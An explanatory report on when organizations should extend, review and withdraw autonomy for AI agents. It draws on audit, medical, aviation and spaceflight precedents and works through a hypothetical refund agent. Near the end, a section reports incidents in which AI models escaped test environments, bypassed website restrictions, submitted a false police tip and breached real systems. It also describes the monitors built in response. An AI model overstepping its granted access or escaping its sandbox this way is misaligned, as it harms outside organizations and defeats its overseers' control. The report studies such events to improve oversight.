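Baumer and colleagues then tested whether a different default would help. They gave 102 students, mostly in business informatics and IT security, a list of 160 permissions at a fictional marketing department and a one-page guide to what each team needed. Half the permissions were excessive. One group started with every permission marked "keep", another with every permission marked "remove", and a third with nothing selected.

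| Starting position | Permissions kept | Share of kept permissions that were excessive | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing selected | 57.8% | 21.0% | 26 minutes |
| Keep | 58.7% | 20.8% | 19 minutes |
| Remove | 51.8% | 22.9% | 21 minutes |

Setting the default to "keep" or "remove" saved time, and people revoked more access when the default was "remove". But they also removed more access that employees needed, and the permissions they kept were no more likely to be necessary. One student in each group accepted the default for every permission.

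All three groups did much better than the reviewers in the case study seem to have. The guide, which real managers rarely have, and the large number of excessive permissions probably both helped. Two of the four researchers work for the company that makes the review software used in the experiment, but the results give little support to the idea they were testing.

The experiment is relevant to expiry dates for autonomy grants. An expiry date changes the default from "keep" to "remove", so a grant ends unless someone renews it. This protects against forgotten grants, but it probably won't improve renewal decisions unless the reviewer also gets better information.

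A better screen may not be enough either. Jaferian and colleagues designed one that took account of what reviewers need to know, and compared it with two commercial products in a 340-person study. People worked more efficiently with the new screen in five of seven tasks, but their accuracy improved in only one task and got worse in another. A company that measured only review speed would have missed this mixed effect on accuracy.

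Access reviews are also too narrow for auditing AI agents. A manager asked whether the refund agent still needs access to the payment system will say yes, because the agent uses it 200 times a day. A standard access review wouldn't check whether the agent is reliable enough to use the system without a clerk.

### Why auditors don't accept a signature

In many companies, a manager reviews a set of figures each month to catch errors, which financial auditors call a management review control. In October 2013, staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American public companies, issued an alert about how to test such controls. The Center for Audit Quality's *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2013 Audit Cycle* (2013) summarizes the alert's guidance that confirming someone signed off on a review provides "little or no evidence by itself"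 that the review works.

Auditors are supposed to look instead at which differences the reviewer noticed, how the reviewer investigated them and what the reviewer concluded. Asking management isn't enough. Auditors also consider whether the reviewer had the competence and authority to do the job, and whether the reports the reviewer relied on were accurate and complete. At the refund desk, auditors would check the order records as well as the clerk.

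Auditors also assess whether the review is precise enough to detect an error of the size that matters. Suppose the head of payment risk reviews the agent's total refunds each month and investigates if they differ from the forecast by more than 5%. At 200 refunds a day and an average of $60, the total for a 30-day month is $360,000, so a difference of up to $18,000 would not be investigated. That is 300 wrong refunds, or ten a day, and removing the clerk would already lose money at two a day. The head of payment risk could do this review carefully every month and never find the problem. Comparing refunds by product or type of complaint would be more precise.

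An auditor who finds no errors in a company's accounts may not conclude that the company's controls work. The auditor has to test the controls themselves. The same rule applies to the manager's 300 clean approvals, and the test at the refund desk could be a seeded check.

These rules are hard to follow. Davis Polk's *Audit Committees Encouraged to Review PCAOB Concerns on Internal Control Audits* reports that, in each year since 2010, about 15% of the audits the PCAOB inspected lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion on internal controls. The PCAOB chooses many audits for inspection because they look risky, so the share among all audits may be lower. Still, these auditors were professionals who knew that a regulator might check their work, while a retailer's internal reviewer has less training and less reason to worry about being checked.

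### Evidence and convention

Of these practices, small and frequent changes have the most support. DORA's surveys link large batches to more failures, and the FCA found higher success rates at firms that released changes more often. The two used different kinds of data, but both findings may reflect that well-run organizations release more often and also have fewer failures. This evidence favors raising the refund agent's ceiling in steps.

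The FCA also found fewer incidents at firms that had kept the same change governance arrangements for more than a year. Those firms may also have had more stable systems and staff, so this isn't strong evidence for any particular form of governance. The advice to keep well-tested rollback plans came from workshop participants and is mostly common sense. The usual criteria for pre-approval, fixed intervals for access reviews, and the separation of duties are based largely on convention.

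A convention can still be worth following, especially when it takes little effort. The retailer doesn't need a controlled trial before it writes down how to bring back the clerk. But a quarterly review of every permission can take hundreds of managers many hours, so an organization that runs one should find out what it catches. It could set up harmless dummy accounts with a few permissions that reviewers ought to revoke, then count how many remain after the review.

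## What do medicine, aviation and spaceflight show about extending trust?

IT departments mostly follow convention in deciding how many times a change must succeed before they pre-approve it. Similar decisions in medicine, aviation and spaceflight put lives at stake. Hospitals decide when a junior doctor may treat patients alone. Aviation regulators had to decide how far from an airport a twin-engine airliner may fly, and NASA had to decide whether to keep launching the space shuttle after its seals came back damaged.

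### How hospitals hand tasks to trainees

Doctors in training have to treat patients before anyone can be sure they will do it well. In 2005, the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed that supervisors make this decision task by task. An entrustable professional activity is a defined piece of clinical work, such as admitting a patient to a ward, that a supervisor may leave to a trainee who has shown enough competence. In the usual version, there are five levels of supervision for each activity:

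1. The trainee only watches.
2. The trainee does the work with a supervisor in the room.
3. The trainee works alone, with a supervisor close enough to come quickly.
4. The trainee works without supervision.
5. The trainee supervises others.

The activities resemble action classes. A trainee may handle routine admissions alone and still need a supervisor in the room for a difficult procedure.

Ten Cate and his colleagues also distinguish three kinds of trust by the evidence behind them. Presumed trust rests on credentials such as a diploma, before the supervisor has seen the trainee work. Initial trust rests on first impressions. Grounded trust comes from seeing the trainee handle different cases over time, and ten Cate wants lasting decisions to rest on it. At the retailer, a vendor's test scores would support only presumed trust. The clerk's 300 approvals seem to support grounded trust,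 but they cover only a day and a half of refunds, which the clerk may not have read, so they are closer to a first impression.

Supervisors sometimes give people more freedom before they have evidence to trust them. In *Bridging the gap*, a study of emergency departments, supervising doctors said they gave first-year doctors more freedom after seeing them assess patients reliably. If a patient was critically ill, they supervised closely or took over, however well they knew the trainee. But they said new doctors sometimes had to work with little supervision when the department was busy.

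A crowded hospital department can reasonably give a new doctor more to do, because a patient may be better off seeing a junior doctor now than a senior one in four hours. But the crowding isn't evidence of the doctor's skill, and colleagues may later mistake the extra freedom for a judgment about the doctor's ability and continue it on quiet nights.

How much a trainee is trusted also depends on the supervisor. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* groups the influences found in earlier studies under trainee, supervisor, task and context, and adds the relationship between trainee and supervisor. Ten Cate's examples include whether the supervisor is strict or lenient and the time of day. Santen, Wolff and colleagues (2018), in *Factors Affecting Entrustment and Autonomy in Emergency Medicine*, held two focus groups with teaching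 doctors and two with trainees, and also arrived at four groups of factors, including how ill the patient is. Interviews and focus groups can identify what doctors consider, or think they consider, but can't measure how much a lenient supervisor or a night shift changes the decision.

The psychological model also separates trusting a trainee from handing over a task. A supervisor can delegate to a trainee they don't trust, for example because nobody else is available. A list of procedures that a trainee performed alone is therefore weak evidence of what the supervisor believed, just as the auto-approve setting is weak evidence of what the refunds manager believed.

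Medical educators take the harm from too little autonomy seriously. *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*, a review of research on supervision, describes harm from both too much supervision and too little. Supervisors who micromanage leave trainees frustrated and poorly prepared for independent work. When supervisors leave trainees almost entirely alone, care is less safe, and the trainees feel overwhelmed and worry that nobody will notice their limits.

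### How twin-engine airliners earned longer routes

US rules once kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flight of an airport where they could land if an engine failed. Airlines wanted a longer limit because two engines cost less to run than three or four, but the regulator made any change depend on the airplanes' reliability.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) extended the limit in stages under rules known as ETOPS, for extended operations. An airplane normally became eligible for 120-minute diversions after 250,000 engine-hours of reliable service, and for 180-minute diversions after at least a year of reliable flying under the 120-minute limit. The engine-hours were the worldwide total for all airplanes with the same combination of airframe and engine, whichever airline flew them. The FAA's *AC 120-42B* lists two later steps, to 138 minutes in 1994 and 207 minutes in 2000.

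The rules also limit how often engines may shut down in flight, averaged over the world fleet for the past 12 months. The current FAA limits are easier to picture as the number of eight-hour flights for each shutdown:

| Approved diversion time | Highest shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Eight-hour flights per shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05, falling to 0.02 once airlines have made required fixes | 1,250, rising to 3,125 |
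| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 3,125 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 6,250 |

A single engine shutdown rarely causes an accident, because the airplane can fly on its other engine. But shutdowns are common enough to count, so regulators can use them to estimate the risk of losing both engines, which is too rare to establish by counting crashes. At a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, one eight-hour flight in 3,125 would lose an engine. The chance that the other engine then fails during a three-hour diversion is about 1 in 17,000. If the two failures are independent, both engines would fail on about one flight in 52 million.

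The calculation depends heavily on engines failing independently. In 1983, all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet lost their oil on a flight from Miami to Nassau because mechanics had left the same seals off each of them. The crew restarted one engine and landed. ETOPS rules now generally prohibit an airline from working on the same critical system of both engines during one maintenance visit.

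Approval requires both a reliable airplane and a qualified airline. To move from 120 minutes to 138, for example, an airline must train its maintenance staff, dispatchers and crews in the differences, according to the FAA. The same two-part requirement would suit AI agents, because a vendor can supply evidence about the model, but only the retailer can show that its order records, limits and staff are ready.

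Exceeding the shutdown limit doesn't automatically end the permission. The manufacturer has to tell airlines how to bring the rate down. An airline with too many shutdowns of its own must look for a common cause and report to the FAA, which can restrict or withdraw the airline's authority if safety requires it. Investigating first makes sense because small numbers vary by chance. An airline that flies 80,000 engine-hours a year at a true rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours would average 1.6 shutdowns a year, but would have three or more in about one year out of five.

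The FAA also created a route to approval that didn't require a service record. In 1994, it set special conditions under which the Boeing 777 could get 180-minute approval at the same time as its basic certification, before any airline had flown it. Boeing had to meet design requirements and complete extensive testing instead. Under today's version of this route, an engine must complete at least 3,000 simulated flight cycles. By the early 2000s, twin-engine fleets were achieving a rate of about 0.01, half the limit for 180 minutes, according to Defense Daily. Engines were improving anyway, so this doesn't prove that the staged rules caused the good results, but each extension was at least based on evidence about the danger in question.

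### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Rubber O-rings in the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets kept hot gas from escaping. On several flights, the gas damaged some of these rings, but the shuttle returned safely. On January 28, 1986, a joint failed shortly after *Challenger* took off, and all seven people aboard died.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA had kept flying the shuttle. In a 1996 book, she described a "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually come to accept departures from a standard as normal. As Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes it, engineers examined the damage, worked out what had gone wrong and applied a fix, such as heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept returning, so the fixes seemed to work, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk.

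Vaughan had expected to find people breaking rules. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she says that the supposed violations she examined followed NASA's rules completely. For example, NASA's waivers came from a formal procedure, though the commission that investigated the accident saw them as reckless disregard of requirements. If she is right, an auditor who checked NASA's files before the accident would have found signatures, analyses and sincere reasons.

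The files would also have contained evidence of danger. The night before the launch, engineers warned about the cold but didn't have enough data to persuade managers. When they discussed temperature, they focused on flights with damaged rings, which had launched in both warm and cool weather. When the commission later added the flights without damage, the link to cold became clear. All four launches with joints at 63°F or below had suffered damage, compared with only three of about 20 warmer ones. The forecast for *Challenger* was far colder than any previous launch.

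NASA had also begun to treat limited damage as evidence of a safety margin. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, objected to the argument that the rings had a safety factor of three because gas had eroded only a third of the depth that would cause failure. The design didn't allow for any erosion, so he took it as a sign that the engineers didn't understand the joint. Under ETOPS, by contrast, an engine shutdown counts against the airplane even if it lands safely. The 24 earlier shuttle flights without a lost crew were also weak evidence of safety, since a record that short can't rule out a 12% risk per flight.

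Some critics think Vaughan's account is too generous to the managers. Roger Boisjoly, a seal expert at the booster manufacturer Morton Thiokol, had warned management a year earlier. According to Aerossurance, others have argued that Thiokol's senior managers worried about how recommending against the launch would affect their bid for a new contract. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, later said that some people at NASA and Thiokol had been untruthful, though people who lie after a disaster may have been sincere before it. Vaughan accepts that normalization can make misconduct easier in other cases, so her critics can ask why it couldn't have done so here.

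Both accounts could be partly right. Years of accepted damage would have made it easier for a manager under commercial pressure to believe that one more launch was safe. But the two accounts point to different precautions. If Vaughan is right, the retailer should decide in advance which refund errors count against the agent, even when nobody loses money. If her critics are right, it matters more that the person who approves the grant doesn't benefit from it.

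### Why a lucky escape looks like success

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested how people react when only chance prevents a failure. In the first study, participants rated a project manager about as highly when the manager's decisions led to a near miss as when they led to a successful mission, but differently when they led to a failure. The participants included NASA employees and contractors as well as students, so experience with space missions doesn't seem to have kept people from treating a near miss as a success.

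The next experiments tested whether near misses also affect people's own choices. Participants operated a simulated Mars rover and could look up estimates of damage to its wheels. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same information about the risk of failure, but only one group also read about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often.

Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Lowering it could have been reasonable, since a rover that survives a storm is some evidence that storms are less dangerous than expected. A permission-change record could likewise contain the correct error rate even though the head of payment risk approved the grant because the last few months had felt safe. A limit set beforehand would make this easier to notice.

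How people hear about a near miss also affects their response. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) describes a hurricane experiment in which people who learned of an earlier, harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than people who learned of none. The effect didn't appear when the near miss came with vivid bad news. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes related research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, in which people took more risk when they interpreted a near miss as a disaster that didn't occur.

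Suppose the refund agent pays a customer twice, and the customer sends the second payment back. The retailer will probably learn less if it logs this as "resolved, no loss" than if it logs "duplicate payment, recovered only because the customer was honest". The experiments used imagined or simulated hazards, so the size of the effect in a real payments team is unknown, but the second entry takes only a few more words.

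### Why people abandon a machine that errs

An organization can also refuse autonomy to an agent that deserves it. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) studied this with statistical models that predicted better than people did. In the first study, 361 participants played admissions officers who had to predict how well business students had done. Some saw a model make 15 predictions, some made 15 themselves, some did both and some did neither. All but the last group also saw the right answers.

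Participants then chose whether their pay for ten more students would depend on the model's predictions or their own. The model's predictions were off by about 22 percentiles on average, and the participants' by about 27. Those who had seen the model's results were still less likely to choose it. Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to rely on it.

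Participants seem to have judged the model and the person by different standards. In all four studies that could test this, seeing the model's errors reduced confidence in the model, but in only one of them did seeing a person's larger errors reduce confidence in the person. When participants were equally confident in both, most chose the person.

The finding held in a larger replication, in which 1,036 people predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Dietvorst and colleagues ran the replication partly because similar earlier studies had given weaker results. In the original version of this task, with 410 people, the effect wasn't statistically reliable among those who had seen the model make better predictions.

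However, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often follow advice more closely when they think it comes from an algorithm than from a person. They also cite earlier research in which people continued to prefer a computer's advice after seeing it make mistakes. The preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm and their own judgment, and among professionals who made forecasts regularly. Similarly, Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, although that comparison is across separate experiments. A clerk whose job the refund agent might replace may therefore judge its errors more harshly than a manager would.

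Letting people keep some control can reduce their resistance. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, 2020) reports that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its predictions, even slightly. A retailer could let its clerk change the agent's refunds by up to $5. This might persuade the clerk to accept the agent, but the retailer should still check whether the changes catch errors, because they aren't a safeguard if they mainly make the clerk comfortable.

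The research on near misses and on algorithms predicts that managers could give the same agent too much autonomy one month and too little the next, even if its error rate stays the same. While its errors happen to cause no harm, managers may feel increasingly safe. After one embarrassing $190 mistake, they may bring back a clerk who misses 14 of every 20 errors. To decide fairly, they would need to compare the agent's mistakes with the clerk's on the same refunds.

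### What carries over to AI agents

A hospital has to learn about each trainee separately, but an organization can combine evidence from identical copies of an agent, much as ETOPS does with airplanes. If the retailer ran the refund agent at 1,000 stores, each with 200 refunds a day, it would see as many refunds in a day as one store sees in nearly three years. Errors too rare for one store to notice would turn up quickly if someone checked for them.

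The copies would also make the same mistakes. A trainee who misunderstands a rule affects their own patients, while an agent that misreads a new return policy could do so at every store on the same morning. At an error rate of 1%, the retailer would pay 2,000 wrong refunds a day, worth $120,000 at $60 each. It therefore makes sense to grant a new permission at a few stores first, even if the combined record looks strong.

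Agents also change faster than doctors or airplanes, and ETOPS offers a precedent for how much of an agent's record should still count after a change. The FAA may accept a shorter service record if there are good grounds, including experience with another airplane, but a significant part of the total must come from the airplane under review. The retailer could likewise count part of the previous version's record toward a new version's, as long as a significant part of the total comes from the new version.

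Agents' greatest advantage is that they are easier to test. A hospital can't have a new doctor treat 10,000 patients before the first shift, and NASA couldn't cheaply launch a shuttle on a very cold day to see what happened. The retailer can replay old refunds and also simulate conditions the agent hasn't yet faced, such as a product recall or a flood of fake complaints, instead of assuming that a good record in ordinary weeks will hold. The Boeing 777 is a precedent for letting such tests replace some of the service record. But engineers understand how engines wear out better than a retailer understands what fraudsters will try next, so tests can replace less of the refund agent's service record.

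The medical argument for early autonomy is weaker for agents. Trainees need to work independently to learn, and without that practice there would be no new senior doctors. An agent doesn't necessarily improve when people stop checking it. Unless the retailer or the vendor uses the results to change the agent, the benefits of early autonomy are saved labor, faster refunds and evidence about live customers. The retailer can weigh each of these against waiting for more tests.

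## When should a grant be reviewed or withdrawn?

An airline can lose its authority to fly long routes if its engines start failing too often. An organization likewise needs a way to withdraw autonomy it has granted to an AI agent. A review trigger is an event, date or threshold that requires someone to reconsider a grant. The strong record for the refund agent contains two: the grant expires on December 10, and the clerk returns if a monthly check of 300 paid refunds finds three or more errors. Neither trigger would alert the retailer if the vendor replaced the model in August.

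### What each trigger can detect

| Trigger | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | A grant that continues only because nobody ended it | Anything that goes wrong before the date |
| New model, prompt or tool | Evidence that comes from an earlier version of the agent | Changes the vendor doesn't announce |
| Growth in volume or value | Possible losses larger than the approver accepted | A riskier mix of refunds with the same total |
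| New kind of case | Work the tests didn't cover, such as gift cards | A new fraud that uses ordinary-looking complaints |
| Breached error threshold | An agent that has become less reliable | Rare but very large losses |
| Incident or near miss | A weakness nobody thought to test for | Incidents nobody notices |
| Fall in reviewer sensitivity | A human check that no longer catches much | Errors unlike the planted ones |
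| Departure of the person who granted it | A grant that nobody now understands or watches | A grantor who stays but stops paying attention |
| Reversal condition comes true | A fact that would have changed the original decision | Concerns the approver never wrote down |

An incident or a breached threshold means something has probably gone wrong already. A new model or a new kind of case is only a reason to suspect that the old evidence no longer applies, so many of the reviews it triggers should leave the grant unchanged.

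Some triggers can work without anyone watching for them. At 200 refunds a day averaging $60, the agent pays out about $12,000 a day. The record caps the daily total at $15,000, so if refunds grow by more than a quarter, the payment system will stop the agent and someone will have to find out why.

Reviewer sensitivity still matters after the clerk stops approving small refunds, because the clerk still approves larger ones and the people who do the monthly check are also reviewers. If the monthly checkers get careless, they will find fewer errors and the agent will appear to improve, so the retailer should plant a few known errors in their sample too.

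### Evidence that expires, and evidence that stops applying

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes rules for connecting an agent's permissions to the evidence behind them. To support a permission, evidence must be valid, meaning that it is authentic and hasn't expired, and applicable, meaning that the conditions under which it was gathered still hold. The retailer's 1,000 checked refunds will always be a true record of what the agent did in April and May, but if the vendor replaces the model in August, they may no longer apply to the agent that is running.

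When a relevant change occurs, the software recalculates what the agent may do, using only evidence that passes both tests. New evidence can restore or widen a permission, but never beyond a limit that a person has set.

The paper tests part of this with a simulated trading agent. At first the agent could place live orders of up to $10,000 on its own. The market then moved into conditions that its earlier evaluation hadn't covered. The agent hadn't changed and its evidence was still valid, but that evidence didn't apply to the new conditions. The software ended live trading and only let the agent propose practice orders of up to $1,000. When the market returned to familiar conditions, the agent got its permissions back.

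Another test applied two policies to the same loss of evidence. Live trading ended under the cautious policy but continued with a $5,000 limit under the more tolerant one. Even if people in an organization agree on what their evidence supports, they have to decide how much risk to accept when that evidence is lost. They should decide this before the trigger occurs, when nobody is under pressure to keep the agent running.

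The software also rejected an order that it had approved before a reduction but had not yet carried out. The refund desk would need the same protection. If the retailer switches off auto-approve at noon, refunds that the agent queued at 11:59 should not go out at 12:05.

These scripted tests with a simulated broker show that the software follows its rules, but not that an organization would choose the right ones. Someone has to list in advance which evidence depends on which conditions, and the software can't respond to a change that nobody has reported to it. A retailer that never recorded "customers don't know that refunds are automatic" as an assumption would get no warning if a fraud forum revealed that they are.

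### How tight should an error threshold be?

The retailer's checkers found 2 errors in 1,000 refunds, so suppose the agent's true error rate is 0.2%. A monthly sample of 300 would contain 0.6 errors on average, but some months would have one or two by chance. The table shows how long it would take, on average, for errors to reach each threshold and the clerk to be brought back, assuming errors are independent and the checkers catch all of them.

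| Errors in 300 that bring the clerk back | Agent still at 0.2% | Agent has slipped to 1% | Agent has slipped to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 2.2 months | 1.1 months | 1.0 months |
| 3 or more | 3.6 years | 1.7 months | 1.1 months |
| 5 or more | Over 200 years | 5.4 months | 1.4 months |
| 8 or more | Practically never | 7.3 years | 3.9 months |

Three is a reasonable threshold for this agent. A threshold of one would bring the clerk back in about 45% of months even if nothing had changed, and staff would soon learn to ignore it. At an error rate of 1%, wrong refunds cost $120 a day, which is more than the $80 of labor saved, and with a threshold of eight the retailer could go on losing money for years.

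Even so, three errors don't prove that the agent has got worse. The original evidence was also compatible with an error rate of 0.63%, just below the break-even rate of 0.67%. An agent with that rate would make at least three errors in about 29% of months. The retailer could therefore bring the clerk back temporarily and check another 1,000 refunds before making a permanent decision.

It could also add up the errors from several months. If the agent's error rate had risen to 1%, three monthly checks would find six or more errors in total about 88% of the time. If the rate were still 0.2%, that would happen only about 1% of the time. The combined count is better for detecting a slow decline, though the monthly threshold detects a sudden one sooner.

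Another weakness of the strong record is that bringing back the clerk after the threshold is crossed would cost more than it saves. Even if the agent had become ten times less reliable, with an error rate of 2%, it would make four wrong refunds a day, costing $240. A clerk who catches 30% of them would save the retailer $72, for $80 of labor. The retailer needs a better fallback, such as a lower ceiling or an approval screen that it has already shown to work.

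### Withdrawing quickly and restoring slowly

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* suggests that an agent may need to lose autonomy faster than it gains it. This makes sense at the refund desk, where a week of unnecessary approvals costs $560 in labor, while a badly malfunctioning agent could pay out up to $15,000 in wrong refunds in a day. The retailer could let anyone on the payments team suspend the permission, but let only the head of payment risk restore it.

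The paper suggests setting a stricter standard for regaining a permission than for keeping it, which is called hysteresis. Its suggested requirements for restoring a permission include a minimum period of observation, tests under unusual conditions and no critical violations. It also suggests cool-down periods, during which an agent can't regain a permission it has lost.

Both are meant to stop an agent from flipping between levels. Suppose the refund agent's error rate is 0.63%, and the retailer uses only the monthly check. Three errors remove the permission, and any later month with fewer than three restores it. The agent would lose the permission about five times every two years, even though it hadn't changed. Each time, the clerk's hours would have to change, and staff would have to remember which rule applied.

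A stricter rule might require a month's wait and no more than two errors in 1,000 newly checked refunds. This would prevent most of the flipping, but it would also keep out good agents. An agent with an error rate of 0.2% would fail about one time in three, so a false alarm could cost the retailer months of labor savings. The paper suggests both rules but doesn't test them. In its trading experiment, the agent's permissions returned as soon as the market recovered.

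*Soei* proposes automatic demotions, which avoid the delay of waiting for a manager to decide whether a problem is serious. But *Soei* also keeps the software that observes the agent separate from any software that restricts it, so that each restriction remains an explicit decision that people can audit and reverse. An automatic demotion should therefore create its own entry in the permission-change record, including the measurement that caused it.

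### Can there be too many triggers?

The main objection to these reviews is that they can become as tedious as approving refunds. Suppose the retailer has 50 grants like this one. At three minutes a check, sampling 300 actions for each grant would take 750 hours a month, which is full-time work for more than four people. Even if every agent stayed at 0.2%, a threshold of three would produce about one false alarm a month, and a threshold of one would produce about 23. If the vendor updated its model six times a year, the updates alone would require 300 reviews a year. A manager with this workload would probably start renewing grants without reading the evidence.

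Automatic expiry is the simplest answer, because it doesn't rely on anyone noticing a problem. If nobody renews the grant, the agent goes back to asking for approval. But people may renew grants by reflex, as they often do in access reviews. December 10 is a bad expiry date for a retailer, because the pressure to renew without reviewing the grant will be greatest during the holiday rush. A date in February would make it easier to refuse.

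An organization can reduce the work by reviewing a sample of grants properly instead of all of them superficially. The retailer might choose 10 of its 45 less risky grants at random each year, but a faulty grant could then go unreviewed for a long time. Even if all ten reviews found no problems, about ten of the 45 grants could still have them.

Risk tiers let reviewers focus on the grants where a mistake would do the most harm. The five grants with the largest possible losses could have every trigger in the table, and the others only an expiry date and a cap. This saves more work than sampling, but it depends on putting grants in the right tier. A permission to refund $20 can grow into one to refund $200, so growth in volume or value should be a trigger for grants in every tier.

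Software can also handle some triggers before they reach a person. When the vendor updates the model, the retailer could automatically replay its stored cases and ask for a review only if the results differ. The trading software similarly ignored a change to a dashboard's colors because no evidence depended on them. Such a filter is safe only to the extent that someone has listed the right dependencies.

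The best arrangement is probably to use risk tiers to decide which grants people examine closely, and to have the rest expire automatically. The retailer should also record how often a review changes a grant. If 40 reviews in a row change nothing, the triggers may be too sensitive, or the reviewers may no longer be examining the grants.

### What has prompted real withdrawals

In October 2026, Anthropic withdrew its models' permission to use the live web in internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites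 belonged to US government agencies.

One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police website for tips about unsolved murders. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that Claude submitted a false tip, which the website filtered out as spam before it reached detectives. This was a near miss, because the police department's filter, not Anthropic's controls, stopped the tip. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal impact and were much less severe than the security incidents it reported earlier in the year. A company that may not have found every case has good reason to suspend access before investigating. But severity alone doesn't explain the timing, because the more serious incidents came first.

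Those incidents occurred during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were running without the usual safeguards, as is standard in such tests, and Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they gained unauthorized access to real systems. As with the Kiro agent at Amazon Web Services, nobody had decided to give them that much access.

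According to Defense One's *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (2026), Anthropic audited its evaluations after an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The audit covered about 141,000 evaluation runs and found three incidents, but it missed a fourth, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff came across the missing transcripts in August, while preparing material for the outside evaluator METR. The fourth incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, long enough for the refund desk to handle about 42,000 refunds. An incident can trigger a review only after somebody notices it, so an organization should measure how long that takes.

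Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A search this large is good evidence about the past, but it depends partly on how well Claude recognizes misconduct by another version of itself.

It isn't clear whether Anthropic had listed any of these events as triggers beforehand. The audit followed an incident at a competitor, and the fourth case turned up during unrelated preparation for an outside review. Other organizations can list both kinds of event as reasons to check their own agents: a serious incident involving a similar agent elsewhere, and an outsider's request for records that nobody has examined.

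Anthropic has since built a much faster trigger. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This could cut a delay of months to seconds for the behavior it recognizes. It might not stop a model that is allowed to use the web from submitting the wrong form, which may be one reason to cut web access as well.

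The company also paused some model training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Reassigned teams had to meet set security criteria before returning to their previous work. An organization that withdraws an agent's autonomy should also set criteria for restoring it. Without them, the agent may regain its autonomy because people tire of the restriction, or never regain it however well it performs.

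## How would an auditor test whether evidence drove the decision?

An auditor who arrives a year after a grant has to reconstruct the decision from settings, dates, test files, messages, staffing figures and other decisions by the same people. None of these can prove on its own that evidence drove the decision, but each can rule out some other explanation. The auditor first searches for grants that nobody logged, because those are the most likely to have had a poor reason. Five tests follow.

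### Finding the grants nobody logged

The auditor exports the history of every setting that affects what the agent can do, and matches each change to a permission-change record. At the retailer, the export would cover the payment system's approval rules and limits, the agent's instructions and tools, the vendor's model versions, and every credential the agent can use, since an agent may act with someone else's. An auditor who checked only the Kiro agent's own settings would have missed the access it inherited from an engineer. Someone outside the refunds team should produce the export, because a person who can change the settings may also be able to edit the history.

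The auditor then works in the other direction, starting from the records of refused permissions and checking the settings to confirm that those permissions stayed off. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action remains possible, from an effective gate, where a rejection prevents the action. If refused permissions were turned on anyway, there is little point in asking what drove the approver's decisions.

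If 6 of 20 changes have no record, tests on the other 14 describe only the decisions that people chose to document, which were probably the better ones. Even if every setting matches its record, a clerk may have stopped reading, and the auditor needs seeded checks to detect that.

### Did the evidence come first?

The auditor compares when the test finished, when the approver opened the results and when someone changed the agent's autonomy setting. These dates should come from the systems that store the files, because people can type any date into a record. A test that finished after the change can't have influenced it. Results that the approver never opened can't have influenced it either, unless somebody briefed the approver on them.

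Evidence gathered before the decision may still not have influenced it. The manager may have ordered the test after making up their mind, or run several tests and filed only the best one. Suppose an agent gets 1% of refunds wrong, and the manager checks five separate samples of 100. There is about a 90% chance that at least one sample contains no errors. The auditor should therefore ask for every test anyone ran, including abandoned ones.

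### Do grants follow the track record?

If evidence drives decisions, agents with better records should get more autonomy, whichever team runs them. To compare requests across action classes, the auditor can divide the upper bound on each agent's error rate by the highest rate the organization can tolerate for that class. Requests with a ratio below 1 should usually succeed, and the others should usually fail. Without this step, a strict decision about deleting databases would look inconsistent with a lenient one about $15 refunds.

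A close match between records and grants doesn't prove that the approver used the evidence. Suppose the approver favors one team and gives it extra staff, who test its agents thoroughly. That team will have both the best records and the most grants. The auditor can learn more by finding pairs of requests with similar records but different outcomes and asking the approver to explain the difference. An approver who usually follows the evidence can still make an exception, so the auditor also can't infer much about any one request from the pattern across many.

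### Does workload predict grants?

The auditor checks whether backlogs, deadlines or staff shortages predict which requests are granted when the evidence is equally good. At a hypothetical company, one manager decided 40 requests in a year. Half arrived in weeks with a high backlog and half in weeks with a low one. A reviewer who didn't know the outcomes rated the evidence files and found the two groups equally strong.

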